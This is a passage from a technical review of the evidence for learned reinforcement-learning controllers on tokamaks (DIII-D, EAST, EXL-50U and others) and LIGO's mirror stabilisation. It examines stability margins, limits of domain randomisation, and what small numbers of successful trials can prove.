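Nearly every step of this argument depends on linearity. With a neural policy or a nonlinear plant, the worst-case cost is generally not quadratic, so no matrix P describes it. A second network usually has to estimate it from samples, and the estimate can be wrong for states that rarely appear in training. The adversary's problem may have many local maxima, and no formula gives the highest one.

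The constraint also has no exact test for a neural loop. For a linear loop, a matrix equation has a suitable solution if and only if the peak gain is below γ. For a neural loop, the matrix inequalities in earlier sections can prove a bound, but they can also fail to prove it for a loop that meets it. Without an exact P, an engineer can't calculate a step size that keeps the next policy robust. On an unstable plant, a network with random initial weights also almost never meets the starting condition.

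*Taming the Adversary* describes methods that add limits on the disturbance gain, or penalties inspired by H-infinity control. These additions require extra tuning and computation. They can guide training towards robust policies, but they guarantee robustness only if someone proves that the trained network satisfies the corresponding conditions at every state in question.

### What practitioners reply

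Practitioners can answer that randomisation often determines whether a policy works on the real machine. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that policies trained without randomisation or noise to ride a robot bicycle on forest trails survived about as often in their own simulator as the randomised ones. On the real bicycle, they vibrated strongly and fell at once. In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated quadrotor balanced a pendulum while its mass, inertia and motor lag varied by up to 10 per cent. The policy trained with these variations earned an average reward of 643, against 440 for one trained on fixed values, though the rewards for both varied widely between runs.

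This is good evidence that randomisation widens the range of plants a policy tolerates, but it doesn't show where that range ends. Training on a wider range doesn't reliably extend it. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a humanoid's error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second after training on a narrow range, 0.20 on a medium one and 0.27 on a wide one. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found one task in which narrow randomisation worked well on plants outside its range, and others in which broader randomisation reduced the benefit. Theory is little help in choosing the training range because, according to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), all known bounds on the loss in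 moving from randomised simulators to reality assume a finite set of actions, whereas voltages and torques are continuous.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important dynamics first, randomising only what remains uncertain, and testing on parameter values and delays held out from training. Classical control engineers choose an uncertainty set in much the same way.

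Practitioners can also make the stronger reply that engineers can look for a certificate after training. The Lyapunov proofs in earlier sections apply to a finished policy, whether its training used averages, an adversary or short episodes. Randomised training may make such a proof easier to find, since it favours policies with some margin for error. But for policies with many inputs and plants with many states, the search for a proof faces the limits on verification described in the previous section.

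## What evidence supported the learned controllers run on tokamaks?

*Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) lists five tokamaks that have run learned magnetic control: TCV, DIII-D, EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U. The evidence for such controllers is usually a set of simulations followed by a few successful discharges.

The first experiments were on TCV, by Degrave and colleagues in 2022 and Tracey and colleagues in 2024. Degrave's policy turned raw magnetic measurements directly into coil commands, whereas classical shape controllers first reconstruct the plasma's outline. Xing and colleagues report that vertical position was among the objectives in both experiments. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model* that Degrave's team trained the policy in a physics simulator and did not change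 its weights afterwards. Later teams have mostly done the same.

On HL-3, Wu and colleagues replaced the physics simulator with a neural network trained on past discharges. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) replaced DIII-D's shape controller with a policy. Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, then trained one on the same machine to follow moving targets with some sensors missing. Wang and Wang, in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Plasma Shape Control via Isoflux Scheme on Superconductor Tokamak*, report four discharges on EAST. Two policies have run on EXL-50U, one controlling plasma current and radial position and the other controlling vertical position.

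| Source | Machine | What the policy controlled | Plant used for training | Tokamak runs reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | HL-3 | Current, position and shape, with 17 coils | Network trained on past discharges | 0.4 s |
| Subbotin and colleagues | DIII-D | Position and shape, with 18 coils | Nonlinear simulator | 11 discharges in the main statistics, and earlier tests of up to 3 s |
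| Sorokin and colleagues | DIII-D | Moving shape targets | Nonlinear simulator | 2 discharges |
| Wang and Wang | EAST | Current and shape, with 12 coils | Linear rigid-plasma model | 4 discharges |
| *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning* | EXL-50U | Current and radial position | Linear rigid-plasma model | More than 10 discharges, up to 0.65 s |
| Xing and colleagues | EXL-50U | Vertical position | Linear model, updated every 10 ms | More than 10 discharges, 0.2 s in the published example |

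The DIII-D, EAST and EXL-50U papers give no gain, phase, delay or disk margin for their policies.

### The vertical loop often stayed classical

In several of these experiments, a classical loop stabilized the plasma's vertical position while the policy controlled slower quantities. On EAST, a separate controller ran the fast coils. In the first EXL-50U experiment, a conventional proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller ran the vertical coils because the policy was too slow. The policy took 0.056 milliseconds on average to compute a command and up to 0.41 milliseconds in the worst case, which fit the 1-millisecond cycle of the other coils but not the faster vertical loop.

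DIII-D is a partial exception. Its standard vertical controller runs 20,000 times a second, and Subbotin and colleagues could leave it on alongside their policy, which ran 4,000 times a second. In one discharge they switched the standard controller off partway through, and the policy held the plasma until the discharge ended, with no change in the quality of control. A learned controller has therefore stabilised the vertical motion on its own on DIII-D as well as on EXL-50U, though the DIII-D paper describes this for only one discharge.

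A learned policy can still affect vertical stability when the vertical loop is classical. The first EXL-50U policy relied more on one pair of coils and less on another than the PID controller did. *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* warns that this "may compromise vertical stability margins" in high-performance plasmas. The coil currents shape the field that makes the plasma unstable, so a policy that redistributes them can raise the growth rate the classical loop must control. Recomputing the equilibrium with the policy's coil currents would give the new growth rate, and from it the new margins, but the paper reports neither.

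### What the teams checked in simulation

Subbotin and colleagues trained four policies in a simulator that models the plasma's magnetic field together with its temperature and density. Each episode began from a state reconstructed from an earlier discharge, with random changes to coil currents and plasma conditions. This randomisation sets the range of conditions used in training. They write that it "clearly defines limits" of the region in which the policy should be robust, but a policy can fail on a plasma inside the range that training happened to miss, and it can also succeed outside the range. One policy trained from a weakly heated reference discharge controlled a plasma with 7.5 megawatts of continuous heating, though with larger errors.

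The training objective also gave little weight to rewards more than about 10 milliseconds ahead, while a vertical instability on DIII-D takes 2.5 to 10 milliseconds to grow by a factor of e. If a deviation in the closed loop grew exponentially at a rate of 5 per second, it would increase by only 5 per cent in 10 milliseconds. However, episodes lasted up to a second, long enough for the same deviation to grow 148-fold, and ended early if the shape was more than 16 cm off. Training therefore had some chance of exposing the deviation.

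As a stronger check, Sorokin and colleagues ran their finished policy in a second simulator, which it had not trained on and which connects to DIII-D's real control software. They ran the classical shape controller there on the same targets. The classical controller had the smaller shape error in all three tasks, for example 1.9 cm against 4.5 cm in the first, but it had been tuned for that operating point. The policy's main advantage is that it can work with about 30 per cent of its magnetic sensors missing.

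On the tokamak, the policy's shape error was 2.6 to 3.4 cm, slightly smaller than in the second simulator. But in one discharge the X-point was 6.9 cm off, compared with 2.8 cm in that simulator and 1.0 cm in the training simulator. Sorokin and colleagues suspect that the real sensor readings have a constant offset, which agreement between the two simulators did not reveal and which the classical reconstruction has been calibrated to correct.

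The HL-3 team had no physics simulator to compare with their learned one. With the learned simulator, training a policy took only 22 minutes on a single graphics card, but the simulator's accuracy depended on its data. When trained on discharges of 300 to 600 kA, it was wrong by 153 kA on a 700 kA discharge. Adding two to four discharges at the higher current to its training data removed about 90 per cent of the average error. All the data came from PID-controlled discharges, but a policy in training tries commands that a PID controller would never give.

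*Plasma Shape Control via Zero-shot Generative Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on the South Korean tokamak KSTAR in which a policy was trained on a learned simulator that could not predict fast instabilities. The policy drove the real plasma into an unstable state and triggered a large tearing mode, an instability in which magnetic field lines break and reconnect.

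Adishchev and colleagues tested a policy for starting up EAST plasmas in simulation on 1,024 targets, with a classical controller handling the vertical motion. The policy formed the required X-points in 86 per cent of the runs and held them to the end in 58 per cent. With this many runs, the sampling error is only about 3 percentage points. Failures were more common at target currents above 300 kA, where only 28 per cent of runs lasted to the end. Adishchev and colleagues call everything below 300 kA "reliably reachable", which is generous because about a quarter of those runs also failed before the end. They intend the policy for designing discharges and don't consider it accurate enough to run the machine.

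### Results on DIII-D and EAST

The largest published set of control errors comes from DIII-D. In 11 discharges with the later policies of Subbotin and colleagues, the plasma's boundary was usually within 1.2 cm of its target on average, and its centre within 0.7 cm. The X-point was typically about 4 cm off vertically. Changes in heating and the injection of fuel pellets had no visible effect on the position of the centre or the X-point. These results are good evidence of accuracy but weaker evidence of stability margins, because the statistics cover only the last 100 milliseconds of each run, chosen to exclude transients, and poor damping is mainly visible in transients.

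On EAST, the policy took over from a PID controller 3 seconds into the first discharge and quickly reduced the errors. After 2.06 seconds, the current in one coil passed its safety limit of 12.5 kA and the protection system ended the discharge. Wang and Wang then tried rescaling the X-point error and filtering out its slow changes. The second discharge lasted until the plasma current had fallen to about 75 kA, when another coil exceeded its limit, and the third ran to completion. In the fourth, the policy, which had trained at 250 kA, held a plasma at 350 kA, but the shape error rose from about 2 cm to 5 cm.

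Wang and Wang attribute the excess coil currents to conditions that were absent from training. A linear calculation suggests that the policy's lack of coil-current inputs also contributed. The policy received eleven errors and commanded twelve coil voltages, so in a linear model at least one combination of coil currents leaves all eleven errors unchanged. Because EAST's coils are superconducting, this combination does not decay through resistance, and even a small constant voltage bias will increase it until a coil reaches its limit. Calculating the eigenvalues of the linearised closed loop would reveal this possible drift as an eigenvalue of zero.

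The paper's abstract also makes the results look better than they are. It puts the error in the magnetic field at the X-point within 2 × 10⁻⁴ tesla, but the root-mean-square (RMS) errors in the four discharges were 10 to 67 times larger. It claims an improvement over PID control without giving PID errors for comparison. Adishchev and colleagues cite a separate 2026 paper on EAST shape control under large transient disturbances, which are a more demanding test because they are more likely to drive the coils to their limits.

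### Learning the unstable loop on EXL-50U

Xing and colleagues used their policy to run the vertical control loop itself, on a machine where vertical control often fails. Of 251 recent discharges, 38 per cent ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma. Vertical runaway caused 77 per cent of the disruptions, so it ended about 29 per cent of all discharges.

They trained the policy on a plant reconstructed from one earlier discharge. The reward at each step was the reduction in the plasma's distance from its target:

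r_t = |Z_{t−1}| − |Z_t|

Over an episode, these terms add up to the initial distance minus the final distance, so without discounting the path between them would not affect the total. Discounting favours getting close early. The reward includes no penalty for coil effort and no bonus for tolerating delay. Training took 100,000 steps of 0.1 milliseconds each, or 10 seconds of simulated plasma time, in episodes of at most 50 milliseconds.

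The main simulated test used a plant reconstructed from a different discharge, with sensor noise, a 190-volt limit and a measurement delay of 1 millisecond. Each controller had to follow a target that rose by 50 mm, stayed there and returned, all within 250 milliseconds.

| Controller | Time to settle within 5 mm | Time-weighted error (10⁻⁵ m·s²) | RMS coil voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 77 ms | 6.7 | 36 V |
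| LQR | never | 96 | 38 V |
| LQR with integral term | 79 ms | 9.2 | 37 V |
| Policy | 10 ms | 14 | 24 V |
| Policy with integral term | 19 ms | 3.1 | 30 V |

The policy used the least voltage and settled as early as the scoring rule allows, but its time-weighted error was twice that of PID. Adding an integral term, which responds to accumulated error, reversed that result. LQR had no such term and never removed its steady offset. The PID controller in this test had an integral time of 5 milliseconds, instead of the 0.4 milliseconds that Xing and colleagues had used to reproduce real discharges, so the table doesn't show how the operating controller would have performed.

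Passing the test with a 1-millisecond delay shows only that the simulated loop tolerates at least that much delay. Xing and colleagues give no gain, phase or delay margin for PID or LQR either. They leave a careful treatment of delay, saturation and changing growth rates to later work.

#### On the tokamak

The policy then controlled the vertical position in more than ten discharges and kept it stable during the flat top, when the plasma current is nearly constant. For seven of them, Xing and colleagues compared the last 100 milliseconds under the existing PID controller with the first 100 milliseconds under the policy. The average error was mostly between 1 and 5 mm for both, but the policy used less coil voltage in all seven. If each controller were equally likely to use less, this result would occur with probability 1/128. However, the policy always ran after the PID controller, so a gradual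 change in the plasma could produce the same pattern.

Lower coil effort is useful, but it doesn't imply a more robust loop. The policy may respond less to noise, or it may have a lower gain, which leaves less margin above the minimum gain an unstable plant needs. In the running example dx/dt = ax + u, reducing k from 4a to 2a lowers the effort but also cuts the tolerable loss of gain from 75 per cent to 50.

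In one discharge, the policy was in control from 550 to 750 milliseconds. The plasma stayed close to its target for the first half of that time. Then the plasma current began to ramp down, and the plasma drifted away from the target and its oscillation grew. Xing and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the changing plasma and the model used in training. An unstable control loop produces a growing oscillation, but growing disturbances could look similar over 100 milliseconds. Stability margins calculated for the ramp-down would help to distinguish the two. The comparison of seven discharges stops at 650 milliseconds, so it excludes the ramp-down.

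### How much do ten successful discharges prove?

Suppose each discharge fails independently with the same probability p. The probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate compatible with such a run, at 95 per cent confidence, is the p for which this probability is 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all ten discharges succeed, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 26 per cent. For the seven discharges in the EXL-50U comparison, the bound is 35 per cent. Lowering it to 5 per cent would take 59 successes with no failures.

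The 26 per cent is not directly comparable with the 29 per cent of EXL-50U discharges that ended in vertical runaway, because the policy controlled only part of each discharge. For example, if discharges last one second, vertical losses are equally likely at any moment, and the policy runs for 0.2 seconds in each of ten discharges, then its exposure to vertical loss equals that of two full discharges. A controller with the existing 29 per cent loss rate would complete two full discharges without a failure about half the time (0.71² = 0.50).

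Tokamak discharges are also not independent. The seven in the comparison fall into two groups by number, with 20150 and 20151 in the first and 20173 to 20175, 20177 and 20179 in the second. Neighbouring discharges probably shared the state of the wall, the sensor calibration and much of the plasma programme. If the discharges within each group shared everything that determines success or failure, the seven amount to two independent trials, and the bound rises from 35 to 78 per cent. The correct bound lies somewhere between these two figures, and the published results do not narrow it further.

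The discharges were not identical. On EAST, the team changed the policy's inputs between runs, so the successes don't all belong to the same controller. Subbotin and colleagues tested several policies on DIII-D with different coil wiring and heating. This variety shows the method working in more than one situation, but it makes a single failure rate hard to define. The rate also applies only to future discharges like the tested ones. Ten successes with a steady plasma current are weak evidence of how a policy will perform during the ramp-down, where the EXL-50U policy visibly got worse.

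A slow instability can also go unnoticed in a short run. If deviations grew exponentially at a rate of 5 per second, a 1 mm error would reach only 1.6 mm in 100 milliseconds, well within the errors that Xing and colleagues measured.

### Could the teams have stated a margin?

The evidence for classical tokamak controllers also comes largely from simulation and operating history. Pesamosca and colleagues did not measure their controller's margins on TCV, and Liu and colleagues gave no figure for their controller's margins on EAST. No classical controller has a proof that covers the nonlinear plasma, so it would be unfair to demand one for a learned controller.

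The classical record is longer, though, and it includes failures. EXL-50U's estimated rate of vertical loss is 29 per cent, based on 251 discharges, plus or minus 6 points if the discharges are treated as independent. That is a poor rate, but engineers know roughly what it is. Classical margins also take little computation. Wai and colleagues calculated a 34-degree phase margin for NSTX-U from a linear model, the same kind used to train three of the policies in the first table.

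For the EXL-50U vertical policy, the calculation is nearly as easy. The basic policy computes each voltage from the latest displacement alone and has no memory. Near the target it is therefore a proportional controller whose gain K is the slope of the network's curve. It has no velocity term. Xing and colleagues approximate the plant, for their LQR design, by

G(s) = c / ((s − γ)(s + b))

where γ is the growth rate, b the decay rate of the stable part and c a constant. With the feedback u = −KZ, this model is stable only if

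b > γ and cK > γb

The first condition doesn't contain K, so if the instability grows faster than the stable part decays, no slope will stabilise this model, and the controller needs velocity or memory. The second condition sets the minimum gain.

With illustrative values of 100 per second for γ and 500 per second for b, twice the minimum gain gives a phase margin of 40 degrees and a delay margin of about 4.4 milliseconds. Ten times the minimum gain gives a phase margin of 30 degrees but a delay margin of only 0.84 milliseconds, so the 1-millisecond delay in the simulated tests would destabilise the loop. Two policies could differ this much in their margins and still look equally accurate in a short run.

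A proper calculation would use the trained network's slope and the full 386-state model, and repeat the analysis for each 10-millisecond update, including those during the ramp-down. It would also account for the factors of 2.3 and 2.6 by which Xing and colleagues corrected the simulated position signal. Those factors are 7 and 8 decibels, more than the 6 decibels of gain margin that aerospace standards commonly require.

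The DIII-D policies were trained on a nonlinear simulator, so to measure their stability margins, an engineer would have to linearise the simulator numerically or add gain and delay until the policy lost control of the plasma. Adding gain and delay would work well in the second simulator used by Sorokin and colleagues, which already runs both the policy and the classical shape controller. Engineers could then compare the two controllers' margins directly.

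## What evidence supported the learned mirror controller at LIGO?

LIGO's learned controller had stronger supporting evidence than the tokamak policies. Its designers fitted a plant model to measurements, stress-tested the policy in simulation, and then used it to control an unstable motion of the real mirrors for up to 55 minutes at a time. They published no gain, phase, delay or disk margin for it, although they gave margins for the linear controllers they compared it with.

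### Why the mirrors need feedback

LIGO detects gravitational waves by comparing the lengths of two 4-kilometre arms, in which laser light bounces between suspended 40-kilogram mirrors. *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (Buchli, Tracey and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural policy that controlled one tilting motion of these mirrors at LIGO in Livingston, Louisiana.

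Roughly 300 kilowatts of light circulates in each arm. When the mirrors tilt, the beam lands off-centre and its pressure twists them with a torque of

τ = 2Py/c

where P is the power, y the distance off-centre and c the speed of light. In the motion called common hard pitch, this torque acts like an extra spring and supplies about nine tenths of the total stiffness. It raises the calculated resonance from 0.57 Hz to 1.86 Hz. The motion is also unstable, so without control the mirrors swing more and more widely, whereas a plasma drifts off in one direction.

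The controller has to act below about 3 Hz, where the instability lies and ground vibration disturbs the mirrors. Above about 8 Hz, the angle sensors measure mostly their own noise. A controller that responds to this noise shakes the mirrors and hides gravitational waves between 10 and 30 Hz, where mergers of heavy black holes would appear. Tilting a mirror changes the measured length by the tilt times the beam's offset from the mirror's centre. With an offset of half a millimetre, a tilt of 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ radians changes the length by 10⁻¹⁹ metres, as much as a loud gravitational wave does.

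The controller's response must therefore fall very steeply between 3 and 10 Hz. In a linear filter, a steeper fall adds phase lag at lower frequencies, which reduces the phase margin. After more than a decade of improvements, Livingston's linear controller has a gain margin of 6 dB and a phase margin of only 15 to 20 degrees, and it still doesn't meet the noise target. The phase margin is below NASA's 30-degree guideline for a launch vehicle's nominal model.

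### Turning frequency requirements into a reward

Deep Loop Shaping is reinforcement learning with a reward based on frequency bands. At every time step, filters pick out chosen bands of the pitch error (the measured tilt) and of the policy's command. Each filter's output v then gets a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + 19^((2v − g − b)/(b − g)))

The score is 0.95 when v equals a "good" level g, and 0.05 when it equals a "bad" level b. For the policy with the lowest noise, Buchli and colleagues used these levels, in the arbitrary "counts" of LIGO's control system:

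| Signal | Band | Good level | Bad level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch error | below 3 Hz | 20 | 300 |
| Command | 8–20 Hz | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Command | 20–30 Hz | 0.01 | 1 |
| Command | above 30 Hz | 0.5 | 100 |

The reward is the product of the scores. A policy that scores 0.95 in three bands and 0.05 in the fourth gets 0.04, whereas an average would give it 0.73. A policy therefore can't make up for failing one requirement by doing well on the others. But no score measures a stability margin, so training favours a margin only to the extent that the policy needs one to score well on the simulated plants.

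The policy computes each command from the last second of measurements and its own earlier commands. A tanh function limits the command to 2,700 counts in either direction. Each training episode lasted 1,024 simulated seconds but ended early if the error became too large. Slow instabilities therefore had far more time to show up than in the 50-millisecond episodes used for EXL-50U.

### From a measured model to the real mirrors

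The team first identified a linear model with one input and one output. They added random noise to the actuator's command while the existing controller held the mirrors, and measured the response. The noise had to be weak because strong noise can knock the interferometer out of resonance with its laser, and recovery takes 30 to 90 minutes. They found the unstable resonance near 2.3 Hz, 24 per cent above the frequency calculated from the physics.

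The model leaves out the upper stages of the mirrors' suspension, which matter below about 0.1 Hz. It also ignores a delay of about 1 millisecond in the control system, which is reasonable because the delay adds less than 1 degree of phase lag at 2.3 Hz.

Training varied the frequency of the unstable resonance by 20 per cent in either direction and the seismic noise from one to five times its nominal level. The frequency range has a sound physical basis, because the mirrors' radii of curvature change by up to 15 metres as they warm up. According to the published formula, changing both mirrors of an arm by that amount moves the resonance by 6 to 8 per cent. A 20 per cent shift would require the circulating power to rise by about half or fall by about 40 per cent.

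Before using a policy on the instrument, the team tested it in simulation under:

- seismic noise up to ten times the nominal level;
- shifts of up to 20 per cent in the frequencies of the unstable resonance and other poles;
- steps, impulses and short oscillating bursts modelled on disturbances seen at LIGO;
- delays of up to 50 control steps, or 195 milliseconds.

Buchli and colleagues list these tests but give no pass criteria, and they show only one result, the response to a single burst. The delay test could have provided a delay margin. At 2.3 Hz, a 195-millisecond delay is a lag of 162 degrees, so the policy probably failed somewhere within the tested range. The test of the unstable resonance used the same range as training, so it could not show how far beyond that range the resonance could move before the policy failed.

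The team also tried the method on a 40-metre prototype interferometer at Caltech. *Deep Loop Shaping* (Andric, 2025) lists some informal tests, apparently from that machine. The researchers switched sensors and an actuator off and on, banged on the vacuum chamber, and turned on the linear controller while the policy was running. The last test resembles a gain-margin test. If the two controllers respond alike, running both doubles the loop gain, so the fact that the loop stayed stable suggests it tolerates an increase of around 6 dB. This is only a rough indication, and it comes from a different loop.

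### Results at Livingston

The team ran two policies, nicknamed "spongebob" and "squidward", at Livingston. The table compares each policy's performance with that of the linear controller just before the policy ran. One count of pitch error is about 2.5 nanoradians.

| Policy and date | Length of run | Command at 10–30 Hz, linear → policy | Reduction | Total pitch error, linear → policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
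| spongebob, 8 August 2024 | 55 minutes | 0.68 → 0.16 counts | 4 times | 28 → 84 nanoradians |
| squidward, 5 December 2024 | 12.5 minutes | 0.79 → 0.025 counts | 32 times | 28 → 83 nanoradians |

Including an earlier spongebob run in April, the runs total well over an hour. Squidward reduced control noise by as much as a factor of 100 in parts of the band, and the noise fell below the design goal of a tenth of the limit set by quantum effects. This is an excellent result, but the longest run and the largest noise reduction came from different policies. Tracey and Buchli (2025), in *Using AI to perceive the universe in greater depth*, write that the controller keeps the system stable "over prolonged periods", but the longest published period for squidward is 12.5 minutes.

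The 30- to 100-fold reduction in mirror motion that LIGO (2025) announced applies only to motion that the controller itself causes in the 10–30 Hz band. The total pitch error roughly tripled, though it stayed well below the limit of 250 nanoradians. The reward allows this tradeoff because it barely favors the smaller error. At the lowest training noise, a pitch error of 11 counts scores 0.96 and one of 33 counts scores 0.94.

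The noise figures also come from calculating how the policy's commands affect the detector's output. They don't show that the detector became more sensitive, because other control loops add noise in the same band. Andric lists three similar loops that the team would have to improve before it could demonstrate a gain in sensitivity.

Buchli and colleagues found that above about 5 Hz, the strength of the policy's output varied more over time than the linear controller's did. This is a drawback because searches for gravitational waves work best when the background noise is steady, and bursts of noise can cause false alarms. The overall reduction in noise outweighed these weak variations, but the variations could start to matter as the detector approaches its quantum limit.

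### Which controllers had margins?

For comparison, the team designed linear controllers by convex optimisation, which finds the best design within a set of constraints when the problem has a suitable form. They required a disk margin of at least 1/2 and used the small-gain theorem to guarantee stability when the unstable resonance moved by up to 20 per cent.

| Controller | Gain margin | Phase margin | Disk margin | Shift in resonance of up to 20% |
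|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, in daily use | 6 dB | 15–20° | not given, at most 0.26–0.35 | no guarantee given |
| Linear, convex optimisation | at least 4.4 dB | at least 28° | at least 0.5 | stability guaranteed |
| Neural policies | not given | not given | not given | covered by sampling in training |

The upper limit on the first disk margin follows from the phase margin, and the gain and phase margins in the second row follow from the disk margin. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *RL for classical feedback control in LIGO* reports a gain margin above 6 dB and a phase margin above 30 degrees for the learned controller. But the controller it describes consists of poles and zeros and regulates the difference in arm length, while the published policies are neural networks that control tilt. Its figures are therefore not reliable evidence about those policies.

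The optimised controllers had better guaranteed phase and disk margins than the controller in daily use, and their predicted performance was similar to that of the neural policies. But Buchli and colleagues judged them unfit for the observatory, partly because the controllers were themselves unstable. Feedback keeps such a controller stable in normal operation, but if a sensor drops out or an actuator saturates, its output can grow uncontrollably.

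Second, they reacted too aggressively. In a simulated burst near the unstable resonance, one optimised controller commanded tens of thousands of counts, well above the simulated actuator's limit of 3,000. A real actuator would clip those commands, and the disk margin would no longer apply. Squidward stayed within its limit of 2,700 counts and reacted gently, though Andric notes that it took longer to settle.

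A better linear design might avoid the second problem. The optimisation limited the average size of the commands under expected noise, but not their peak during a burst. Engineers can add a peak limit for a chosen disturbance and keep the problem convex, but requiring the controller itself to be stable is harder because it makes the problem nonconvex. Squidward outperformed the optimised controllers that had a similar length of memory, but Buchli and colleagues point out that their small-gain constraint may have excluded better linear designs. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that low noise requires a nonlinear controller.

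Andric's slides give a different reason for rejecting the optimised controllers: they were not robust to changes in the plant. This is hard to reconcile with the guarantee for a 20 per cent shift in the resonance. The slides may refer to other changes, or to a loss of performance rather than stability.

### Could the team measure the policy's margins?

This loop suits margin analysis much better than a tokamak's. It has one input and one output, and the linear model matches the real mirrors well above 0.1 Hz. The plant changes over hours, whereas a plasma can change within milliseconds. Squidward's 12.5-minute run contained about 1,700 cycles at 2.3 Hz, enough to average out a lot of noise even with a weak test signal. The team already identifies the plant by injecting noise into the closed loop. Doing the same with the policy in control would give the policy's Nyquist curve.

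Engineers would have to repeat the measurement at several signal sizes, because Buchli and colleagues found that the policy's response is clearly nonlinear above about 2.5 Hz, just above the unstable resonance.

The team could also calculate the margins for small deviations by linearising the policy and combining it with the identified plant model. Outsiders can't easily do this because the team has published the plant model but doesn't list the policy's weights among the available materials.

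### What an hour of operation leaves untested

A run of 12.5 minutes is long enough to expose even a slow instability under the conditions of that day, but it is much weaker evidence about rare failures. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, squidward's run without one shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is below about 14 per hour. To show with the same confidence that failures happen less than once a week, the controller would have to run for three weeks without one.

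An hour is also too short to include most of the conditions the controller would face in daily use. The mirrors take a few hours to reach thermal equilibrium, so none of the published runs followed the plant through a full warm-up. LIGO's controllers must also cope with rare large disturbances, such as distant earthquakes and unusually strong ground vibration from ocean waves. The policy ran during ordinary seismic activity at Livingston, but its response to these larger disturbances is known only from simulation.

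Presentations in 2026 added no new evidence. In February, *Instrument development* (Andrić, 2026) still showed only the 2024 runs at Livingston. Planned work included reliable operation in high noise, a steadier controller output and a trial on Virgo, the gravitational-wave detector in Italy. The abstract of Buchli's April talk, *Improving mirror stabilization control of a gravitational wave observatory*, reports the same results as the 2025 paper.

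Longer trials would be less risky at LIGO than on a large tokamak. LIGO's control system limits the policy's commands, and a loss of control typically interrupts observing for 30 to 90 minutes, whereas a plasma that hits the wall of a tokamak can damage the machine. The main obstacle is that engineering tests take up instrument time that could otherwise be used for astronomy.
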